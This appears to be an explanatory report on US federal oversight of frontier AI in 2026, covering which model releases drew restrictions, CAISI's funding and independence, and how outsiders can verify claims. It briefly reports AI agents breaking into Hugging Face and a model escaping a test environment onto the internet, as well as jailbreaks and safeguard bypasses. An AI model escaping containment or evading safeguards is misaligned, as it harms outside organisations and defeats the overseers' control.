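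Securities law could add some pressure as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Investors can sue a public company that misleads them about something important, which might include its safety controls. Both kinds of law depend on someone discovering that a statement was false, but the accord does not require companies to publish the evidence.

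The accord's four layers closely resemble the system that US public companies use to prevent accounting fraud, which also combines internal controls, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Congress made much of that system compulsory in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The act also created a board under the SEC to inspect the auditors, and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Enron had an outside auditor and a board audit committee, so lawmakers had good reason to think that those layers needed someone to check them.

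Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official quoted by Huamani and Chan, suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. Airlines have strong commercial reasons to fly safely, but they also answer to a federal regulator, and a separate federal agency investigates crashes and publishes its findings. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR did some of the work of a crash investigator, but it had no legal power to demand OpenAI's records.

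The objection that nobody checks compliance is therefore strong, even for people who oppose licensing AI models. The government could have CAISI collect the auditors' reports and publish a list of companies that had submitted them, without gaining any power over releases. Companies could also voluntarily publish summaries. Some signatories seem to expect more than the current text, since Amodei and Zuckerberg each called the accord "a start".

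## Which model releases and incidents draw a federal response?

In 2026 federal officials visibly limited who could use American models three times, and each time the models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They reportedly stopped Anthropic from sharing Claude Mythos Preview more widely in the spring. In June they required export licences for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners. Most other releases led to routine testing, or to nothing that outsiders could see. Cyber capability is the best single predictor of a response, though OpenAI released a much stronger model in September without any public restriction.

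### Routine testing and responses to events

Under a testing agreement, CAISI evaluates a model because its release is approaching, whether or not anyone is worried about it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model, quotes Anthropic's system cards on two such tests. CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, and one week with Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Neither model seems to have drawn any further federal action. A developer can also ask for a review under the August framework without anything having gone wrong.

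A federal response begins with an event, such as Amazon's discovery of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government had already helped test those safeguards, so routine testing did not directly lead to the June restrictions.

GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release before the launch, and nobody has reported a specific flaw that prompted the request. But they made it about two weeks after restricting Fable 5, so they were probably reacting to that episode as well as to the new model.

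### Releases from April to December 2026

The table covers major American releases and the leading Chinese open-weight models. "Unconfirmed" means it is unclear whether the developer's system card mentions testing by the US government. "None visible" means there is no known public action aimed at that model. The dates for Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

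| Release in 2026 | Model | US government testing, according to the system card or developer | Public federal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, selected organisations | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic said it had discussed the model's cyber abilities with officials | Warning to banks, reported limits on access, then an executive order |
| April (card dated 7 April) | Grok 4.20 | Unconfirmed | None visible |
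| April | Meta's Muse Spark | Unconfirmed; Meta had no testing agreement | Officials later pressed Meta to sign one |
| April | GPT-5.5 | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| By the end of April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI needed no agreement | Public CAISI evaluation in May |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5's safeguards | Export licence requirement from 12 June |
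| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | CAISI needed no agreement | Public CAISI assessment on 17 July |
| 26 June, selected organisations; 9 July, public | GPT-5.6 | The card's section on safeguards covers British and private testers, not CAISI | Request to limit the first launch to approved partners |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | CAISI needed no agreement | Public assessment with the UK institute on 23 July |
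| July | Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google said it gave the government the model before release | None visible |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| August | GLM-5.3 | CAISI needed no agreement | Public CAISI evaluation in September |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | The card's sections on cyber tests and safeguards cover private testers only | Government review, according to Sam Altman |
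| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| By 28 October, selected users | Gemini 4 Carbon | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unconfirmed | None visible |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Unconfirmed | None visible |

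If a system card does not mention government testing, that is only weak evidence that the government did not test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits outside cyber tests to the private firm Irregular, and safeguard tests to the non-profit SecureBio and four private red-teaming organisations. Those sections do not mention CAISI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, does not mention any government role either. But Altman has publicly described a government review of Astra.

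Google has disclosed even less about some of its testers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company did not name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3, so readers could not tell whether they included a government institute.

The column on federal action has a similar problem. Officials have reportedly reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so some releases marked "none visible" probably had a private review. The NSA could also have designated a model as covered without announcing it. In those cases, officials may have had no concerns, or they may have raised concerns that nobody disclosed.

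### Cyber capability

Officials mostly left weaker models alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 said the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic released Sonnet 5 on 30 June, the same day Lutnick lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Neither release drew a visible response, although officials had just shown they were willing to take an Anthropic model offline.

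But capability alone doesn't explain the federal response to the strongest models. GPT-5.5 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at cyber tasks in British tests, yet federal officials did not limit OpenAI's sharing of it in the same way. GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer exception. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability, one level above GPT-5.6.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack after 29 hours. The first target lacked some of the normal protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so the two sets of tests suggest somewhat different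 levels of danger.

Officials were no stricter with Astra than with the less capable GPT-5.6, so capability alone did not determine their response. One likely reason they weren't stricter is that OpenAI had already restricted Astra itself. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

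The August framework had also given officials a way to raise concerns privately before the launch. They may have helped decide who got Astra first, since the White House was still messaging companies about trusted partners two weeks after its release.

Anthropic has followed a similar approach since June. When it released Fable 5.1 to the public in September, it limited direct access to Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* judged Fable 5.1 the most capable public model at its release "by a healthy margin", but officials placed no visible restriction on it. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its November models, invites organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. Officials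 have less reason to step in when a developer already screens users of its most dangerous version.

### A demonstrated failure of safeguards

Officials restricted Fable 5 after Amazon got past some of its safeguards, but they did not respond in the same way to what looks like a more serious failure in GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before the public launch. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and did not seem to make the model less capable, and some worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing attacks. Testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic described Amazon's method as narrow.

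OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, nine days after Lutnick lifted the Fable 5 restrictions, and no new restriction followed.

Several things may explain the difference. The British testers found the problems before the public had the model, and OpenAI fixed the examples they reported. American officials had already influenced which customers got GPT-5.6 first. They may also have considered Fable 5 more dangerous once someone got past its safeguards. It isn't clear whether they knew about the British results before the launch.

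The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported another incident in November. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that federal investigators developed detailed attack plans using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the companies' safeguards. The GAO can report such a failure but has no power to restrict a product.

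No agency appears to have restricted any of the four products by early December, less than three weeks after the report. A response could still come, but Executive Order 14409 bases its review on cyber capabilities and does not provide for action against a chatbot that helps plan a physical attack. The companies' testing agreements with CAISI could cover such risks, though they leave any fix to the developer.

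### Harm to other organisations

The federal government responded faster and more forcefully to the danger officials saw in Fable 5 than to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which is the clearest known case of harm to outsiders. Lutnick ordered the licence requirement within three days of Fable 5's release, although officials have not publicly named anyone harmed by the model. The main federal response to the break-in was the voluntary September accord, which came at least about two months later and also covered companies that had not reported an incident.

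OpenAI acted sooner, pausing some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation of its systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August. These steps may have made officials less inclined to intervene, but there is no public evidence that the government requested or checked them.

The difference in speed may also reflect which legal powers officials had. They could use export controls to stop customers from using Fable 5, but restricting customers' access would have done little to stop agents from escaping during OpenAI's own tests. Harm to third parties evidently led to political pressure, but officials had no ready-made legal tool for this kind of accident.

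### Foreign origin

For Chinese models, officials have relied on CAISI's public assessments, which seem to focus on models among the most capable open-weight ones. For example, CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

An assessment can help American companies decide how urgently to fix their software, but it does not stop anyone from downloading the model. It can also come late. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment 31 days after the model's release, though CAISI and the British institute needed only seven days for Kimi K3.

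Whether a model is foreign therefore seems to affect which tool officials choose more than how strict they are. The June licence requirement burdened an American developer much more than any of these assessments burdened a Chinese one, partly because export controls are a poor way to keep a Chinese model away from Americans.

### Press attention and relations with the White House

Press attention does little to explain the June restrictions, because officials acted after private warnings from Amazon and other companies, before journalists had reported on the weakness. Astra had a highly publicised launch but faced no public restriction. Publicity probably mattered more in September, when resignations and reports about the break-ins increased pressure on both the companies and the White House.

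Press coverage also affects which responses outsiders can see. Reporters revealed the limits on Mythos Preview and the request to OpenAI, neither of which the government had announced. They are more likely to uncover an argument between Anthropic and the White House than a quiet call to a less famous developer, so controversial companies may look more closely watched than they are.

Poor relations with the administration probably hurt Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Defense Department when officials limited Mythos Preview. But poor relations were not enough to cause a restriction, since Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 came out soon afterwards without any visible interference. Nor were they necessary for one, since officials also limited GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had publicly supported cooperation with the government.

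How a company responds to a request may matter more than its reputation. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 and avoided a formal order. Anthropic objected when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5, and Lutnick's letter followed.

### Tools at each stage

Officials have the most options before release, when a company can still change its plans without cutting off customers, but the tools designed for that stage are voluntary. After release, officials can use stronger legal powers, though these may disrupt many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

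| Stage | Tools | Example from 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testing agreements, the August framework and requests for a limited launch | Approved partners for GPT-5.6 | The developer can refuse |
| After release | Export controls, advice on fixing safeguards and public assessments | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Officials cannot recall downloaded weights, and export controls do not cover purely domestic use |
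| After an incident | Investigations, prosecutions and lawsuits under existing laws, or new voluntary promises | September accord | The harm has already happened, and existing laws fit accidents by AI agents poorly |

These tools also affect one another. Since the June restrictions, a company may take a request for a limited launch more seriously than its legal status suggests, particularly if the company expects to need officials' goodwill for its next release.

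### How much three cases can show

Three restrictions are too few to tell which of the possible causes mattered. Two of them involved Anthropic, and all three began before the August framework was ready. By September, models were more capable, companies had stronger safeguards and officials had a regular review process. Any of these changes could explain why officials treated Astra differently.

The cases also influenced one another. Officials were still negotiating with Anthropic over Fable 5 when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that resisted. A new release that separated the two leading explanations would be a better test. If officials restricted a model with modest cyber abilities from a company they disliked, politics would look more important. If they restricted a top cyber model from a company that was on good terms with the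 White House and had cooperated fully, that would be stronger evidence that capability matters most.

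## How independent and well resourced is the federal testing centre?

CAISI has a small budget and little protection from political pressure. Its 2026 budget was about $15 million, and it has had no permanent director since July. White House officials reportedly told it in June to pause its public reports, and by autumn they wanted its senior staff to answer to them. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed one of its findings, but the pause makes that harder to check.

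### Money and staff

For fiscal year 2026, Congress let NIST spend "up to $10,000,000" on CAISI, out of at least $55 million for the agency's AI work, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. The wording sets no minimum. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' technology. The full appropriation plus half the loan would give the centre $15 million for one year.

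ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million if the second includes the loan in CAISI's funding.

CAISI does not seem to publish a headcount. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the British institute's staff at roughly 100. Transformer says that institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests CAISI has about 30 people to test unreleased American models, evaluate Chinese ones, write guidelines and work with other agencies.

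According to Transformer, many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. ABC News mentions staff departures but doesn't give a number. The team is small enough that losing two or three specialists could end a line of testing.

The staff shortage may already be affecting CAISI's results. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. But CAISI may have reported some privately, and developers choose what to include in the cards.

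The table compares CAISI's funding with proposals to increase it. The figures for the House bill come from Roll Call (2026), and the cost estimate comes from the think tank IFP.

| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's funding in 2026 | About $15 million | $10 million from Congress, the rest from the loan |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | The committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
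| IFP's estimate for CAISI's assigned tasks | Up to $84 million | An estimate only |
| UK AI Security Institute's budget | About $80–90 million a year | Implied by the comparisons above |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Lawmakers had not introduced it by July 2026 |

IFP's estimate includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and tracking new models. If the estimate is roughly right, even the House bill would pay for only about a quarter of what the government has asked CAISI to do.

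The $20 million isn't certain either, because the bill would only authorise the spending. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations act. Transformer's sources said lawmakers had wanted more, but a House rule kept the bill within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

In May, that committee considered a proposal to cut NIST's budget by $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). A month earlier, in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), other House members had urged the committee to fully fund NIST's AI work. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, but no final funding figure for CAISI appears to be public.

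A small budget also makes CAISI more dependent on the companies it tests. It already needs their consent to see unreleased models, and in June Anthropic promised the government computing power and staff for joint research. The help is useful, but CAISI could more easily risk a dispute with a developer if it could pay for its own computing.

### Three leaders in four months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer, which attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving government in early 2025. Fortune (2026) suggests that the company's hiring of former Biden officials may have soured its relations with Trump's technology advisers.

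Accounts of Burns's removal differ slightly. ABC News reports that the government hired and fired him within days. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, described a change of plan about who would direct the centre, and later withdrew a statement that Burns would leave CAISI. He may have lost the directorship first and his place at CAISI later.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns at the end of April. Axios reported that in early May he called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July, and a department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist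 Party, later wrote that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. The department has confirmed only that Fall resigned.

Arvind Raman then became acting director of CAISI while already running its parent agency, NIST. NIST (2026) had announced in early July that Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, was its new director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent head of CAISI "in the coming weeks", but more than three months later ABC News reported that the post was still vacant.

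The turnover probably weakens CAISI in arguments with the rest of the government. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to push for a report to be published, and any successor will know how quickly Burns lost the post.

### Another new name

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) soon after Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence". By late November, the centre's page on the NIST website used the new name everywhere except in the title of the GLM-5.2 assessment.

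Other agencies have been less consistent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some still write "AI", although Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". The House bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore its old initials.

### The pause on public reports

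On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which cited unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

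The Journal linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report could show attackers which model to use and what it does best. CAISI could reduce that risk by publishing scores and general conclusions without the details of successful attacks, as it has done with Chinese models.

Rivalry between agencies may have contributed to the pause. Some officials told the Journal that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that Trump's AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort", but did not confirm or deny the pause.

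Some assessments still came out despite the pause. NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed that month, and an evaluation of GLM-5.3 came out in September. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", at least for the months since June.

All three publications were about Chinese open-weight models. This may be because officials prefer reports that show American models ahead, or simply because CAISI can download these models without an agreement and so has no developer's secrets to protect.

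The effect of the pause is harder to measure for American models because CAISI had published so little about them before June. Its best-known reports on pre-release tests of American models cover Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 and date from 2024. The public still learns something about American models from CAISI's assessments of Chinese models, which include American models' scores for comparison.

In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explaining why, according to Transformer.

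### Questions from Congress

Republicans and Democrats have both objected to the pause. In *CAISI Letter* on 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported a strong role for the NSA but wanted it and CAISI to work together. He argued that CAISI's reports help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

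Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, asking for "specific justifications" for the leadership changes, the missing web pages and the blocked reports. He also asked how the department would handle the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director. He cited a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet that month.

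Khanna's other complaint was about censorship and propaganda. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. CAISI did so for Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025, but its main findings on GLM-5.2 were about the model's abilities and security. Khanna asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and set a deadline of 1 September for a reply. No reply appears to be public.

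### Reporting to the White House

The White House may have helped run CAISI since spring. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a 12 October story in The Information, in which a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns, and two months before Cairncross reportedly helped impose the pause.

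The Information also reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. If CAISI has about 30 staff, those three would be roughly a tenth of them. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

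On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House arrangement was informal. The report, which ABC News carried, relied on two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The AP did not identify the White House office involved, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

Two unnamed former officials are weak evidence for the story, since they may know only part of what was agreed and may dislike the change. But The Information had relied on people still in government, and both accounts support the same conclusion. Neither account makes clear whether the three officials moved, or whether the informal arrangement replaced that plan or was part of it.

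CAISI formally remains part of NIST, but an informal arrangement could matter a great deal because it may leave no record of who can delay a report or overrule a conclusion. CAISI also has no statute of its own defining its duties, though the House bill would provide one.

### Political influence or a stronger voice?

Critics quoted by the Associated Press (AP) worry that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make AI policy. The AP compares CAISI with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

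Political pressure could skew CAISI's findings in either direction. The White House has quarrelled with Anthropic, so it might want CAISI to exaggerate a weakness in one of the company's models. It also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, which gives it a reason to play down problems in models from companies it likes.

Some signs suggest that CAISI's staff have kept their own judgement. CAISI published scores that partly contradicted Lutnick's 2025 boast about DeepSeek's weakness. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers also praised Fable 5's safeguards, even though Lutnick had restricted the model. However, the scores came before the reported White House role, and the account of the praise comes from Anthropic, which has a lot at stake.

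The Fable 5 case also supports the argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House, because even an independent tester can achieve little if nobody consults it before making a decision. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the restrictions, yet its results had little influence on the decision. CAISI was also absent from the White House's list for Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

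The British institute shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does, according to Transformer. But British ministers have less at stake when the institute criticises a frontier model, because the developer is usually an American company.

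CAISI would also be exposed to politics if it stayed in the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is a political appointee, and the department's main job is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War departments because promoting growth could conflict with safety.

The argument that closeness to the White House would bring money is weaker. Kratsios's office has a budget of only $8 million, with no increase requested for 2027, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). The office cannot fund CAISI itself, though Kratsios could press for more money in the president's next budget. White House support may also be unreliable, since Axios reported in June that Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had clashed over the administration's response to AI.

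The budget will be the easiest part of this argument to check. If CAISI's 2027 funding rises well above $20 million and it hires many more testers, supporters of the move will have a good case, especially if the White House asked for the increase. A decision that officials changed because of a CAISI test would be evidence of influence. An early clue may come from Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reports that it has 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should be due around the start of February 2027. If the published version doesn't use CAISI's tests, the centre probably hasn't gained much prominence.

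Political interference is harder to detect because the public sees only final reports. The best evidence would be earlier drafts, which Congress or a government watchdog could request, or testimony from the staff who wrote them. Comparing CAISI's results with those of its British counterpart is a partial check when both test the same model. One disagreement would prove little, since the testers may have had different amounts of time or access. If CAISI were repeatedly gentler than the British institute on companies the White House favoured, and harsher on those it disliked, political pressure would be the most likely explanation.

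## How can an outsider establish what was tested and decided?

An outsider can usually establish what the president signed and what agencies announced. It is much harder to find out which models the government tested and what it learned. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had published reports on only about one in eight. For the rest, outsiders depend on developers, lawmakers, lawyers and journalists, who often have only partial information.

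### What each kind of source can prove

| Source | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Register | The exact wording and date of a signed order | Whether agencies carried it out |
| Agency announcement | That an agreement or test exists | Terms and findings the agency left out |
| System card | That a developer reports an outside test | Often the results |
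| Company statement | The company's own actions and position | The other side's account |
| Letter from members of Congress | What they asked, and when | Whether the facts behind the question are right |
| Congressional research report | What public laws and documents provide | Classified or unpublished terms |
| Law firm analysis | How specialists read a legal text | How a court would read it |
| Press report citing unnamed officials | That a reporter's sources gave this account | Who they are and what they wanted |

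The Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, settles most disputes about the wording of an executive order. It does not show whether agencies met the order's deadlines, and it omits some binding decisions. Lutnick's letters to Anthropic do not seem to have appeared there, so someone who searched only the register would miss the strongest restriction of 2026.

Agencies choose what to announce, so less prominent documents are also worth finding. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in March include terms of the testing agreements missing from its press announcements. Under these terms, CAISI and the developers share test results in confidence, and developers waive their terms of service so that testers can try to jailbreak their models. CAISI's interagency taskforce also passes findings to national security agencies. Its members in March were CAISI,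 the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War.

NIST's slides include an ambiguous line, "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". GSA is the General Services Administration, which handles much government purchasing. At the time, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly announced agreements. CAISI may already have signed with a third developer, or whoever made the slide may have counted differently.

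Official documents can also contradict each other. NIST's web summary of the 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 reports a score of 36% on a set of British hacking tasks, ten points behind the best comparison model. The full technical report by the two governments' testing institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists o1 at 46%, level with the best comparison model. Neither document explains the difference. The technical report is probably the better source because it describes the method in detail, but a careful writer would mention both scores.

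A system card can confirm that a government test took place. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* names the American and British institutes as testers of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's card for o1 also confirms that the institutes tested the model but leaves out their results, which NIST published 13 days after the model's release.

A government test does not amount to approval, even if a company advertises it as one. US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat their o1 results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The version they tested also lacked some safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version.

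Companies know more than anyone else about their own actions, but they want to look good, so their statements are most credible when they embarrass the company. OpenAI's admission that its agents had broken into Hugging Face is stronger evidence than a developer's praise for its own safeguards.

Letters from Congress often rely on published news reports, so they should not count as separate confirmation of those reports. Congressional Research Service reports are more careful, but they also rely mostly on public documents. Law firms are good at working out who has a legal duty, because their clients need to know. They are less reliable on incidental facts. Mayer Brown, for example, wrote that two of Lutnick's letters were one week apart, when they were two weeks apart.

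Press reports citing unnamed officials are often the only evidence of a private decision, and readers can easily mistake several articles for several independent sources. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The next day, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed another outlet's report of the same instruction. Both articles probably relied on the same group of unnamed people.

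Readers can sometimes check a press claim against a public record. For example, ABC News overstated the case when it reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Besides the reports on Chinese models, NIST's running list of CAISI publications includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing.

### What stays hidden

Much of the most useful evidence is not public:

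- the full texts of the testing agreements;
- the classified threshold for covered frontier models, and the tasks behind it;
- the August framework;
- the names of most trusted partners;
- most test results for American models, and often the fact that a test took place.

The government keeps this information private for different reasons. It has classified the benchmark, while the agreements protect companies' confidential information. Other material may just be unpublished. The reason matters when someone requests a record under the Freedom of Information Act, which has separate exemptions for classified information and trade secrets. An unclassified record with no commercial details would be easier to obtain.

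This secrecy also means that when CAISI has not published a report on a model, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it found no problem, found one and told only the developer, or never tested the model.

### How to check a claim

Most claims about federal AI policy take only a few minutes to check, using these steps:

1. Find the primary text. The Federal Register prints executive orders, and NIST's website has CAISI's public reports. Check whether the agency has changed the page, and save a copy. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, for example, but NIST updated the page on 12 August.
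2. Date the event itself as well as the announcement. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out nine days after CAISI had finished the work, so the publication date alone makes CAISI look slower than it was.
3. Separate a draft from a signed order. Reporters described the June order in detail before Trump signed it. An article that gives the government 90 days of access is probably describing the unsigned May draft.
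4. Separate a request from a requirement by checking whom the words bind. Under the text in the Federal Register, agencies "shall" design a framework through which developers "would be able to" share models. The first phrase is an instruction to officials, and the second gives companies an option. Lutnick's June letter was different because it threatened Anthropic with penalties.
5. Record who asserts what, and how they know. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered Protect Democracy's lawsuit under a headline about hidden corruption. The lawsuit proves that the group sued and made allegations, but not that anyone acted corruptly.

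When an article cites another article, an outsider can follow the citations back to a document or a person with direct knowledge. If the citations end with an unnamed official, anyone repeating the claim should keep words such as "reportedly".

### Three errors in public reporting

Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2026) reports that Trump signed the order on 21 May, but the Federal Register text and the entry in the Federal Register office's separate collection of presidential documents are both dated 2 June. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May, which Trump called off that day. The article may have been based on advance coverage that nobody updated.

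Reading the order itself would have prevented two other mistakes in the same article. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that CAISI would run the testing programme, whereas the order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge. The article also warned readers about a "separate 90-day pre-launch review order", but there seems to have been no such order, only the unsigned May draft.

Under the executive order, developers would give the government access to frontier models 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* instead reports that they would provide access 30 days before releasing a model to the public.

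JURIST also left out the words "up to", which turned a maximum into a fixed period. A developer that offers officials two weeks is still within the order's terms. Cameron (2026) was more careful, writing in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that the order "asks" companies to share models for up to 30 days before releasing them "more widely". That is compatible with the text, but many readers would take "more widely" to mean public release.

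NIST announced the government's first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Some accounts date them to 2025, possibly because the centre took the name CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements. The announcement may also cause confusion because it carries a second date, 4 February 2025, when NIST updated the page.

The year matters because an account that starts in 2025 makes agreements that began under Biden look like a Trump administration initiative.

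### How many evaluations have a public report?

On 5 May 2026, NIST said that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations". The preceding sentence in NIST's statement describes testing under agreements with developers, both before and after release. It is unclear whether "such" refers only to evaluations of those developers' models or also to those of Chinese models, which CAISI tests without an agreement.

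By that date, the centre had published five main evaluation reports:

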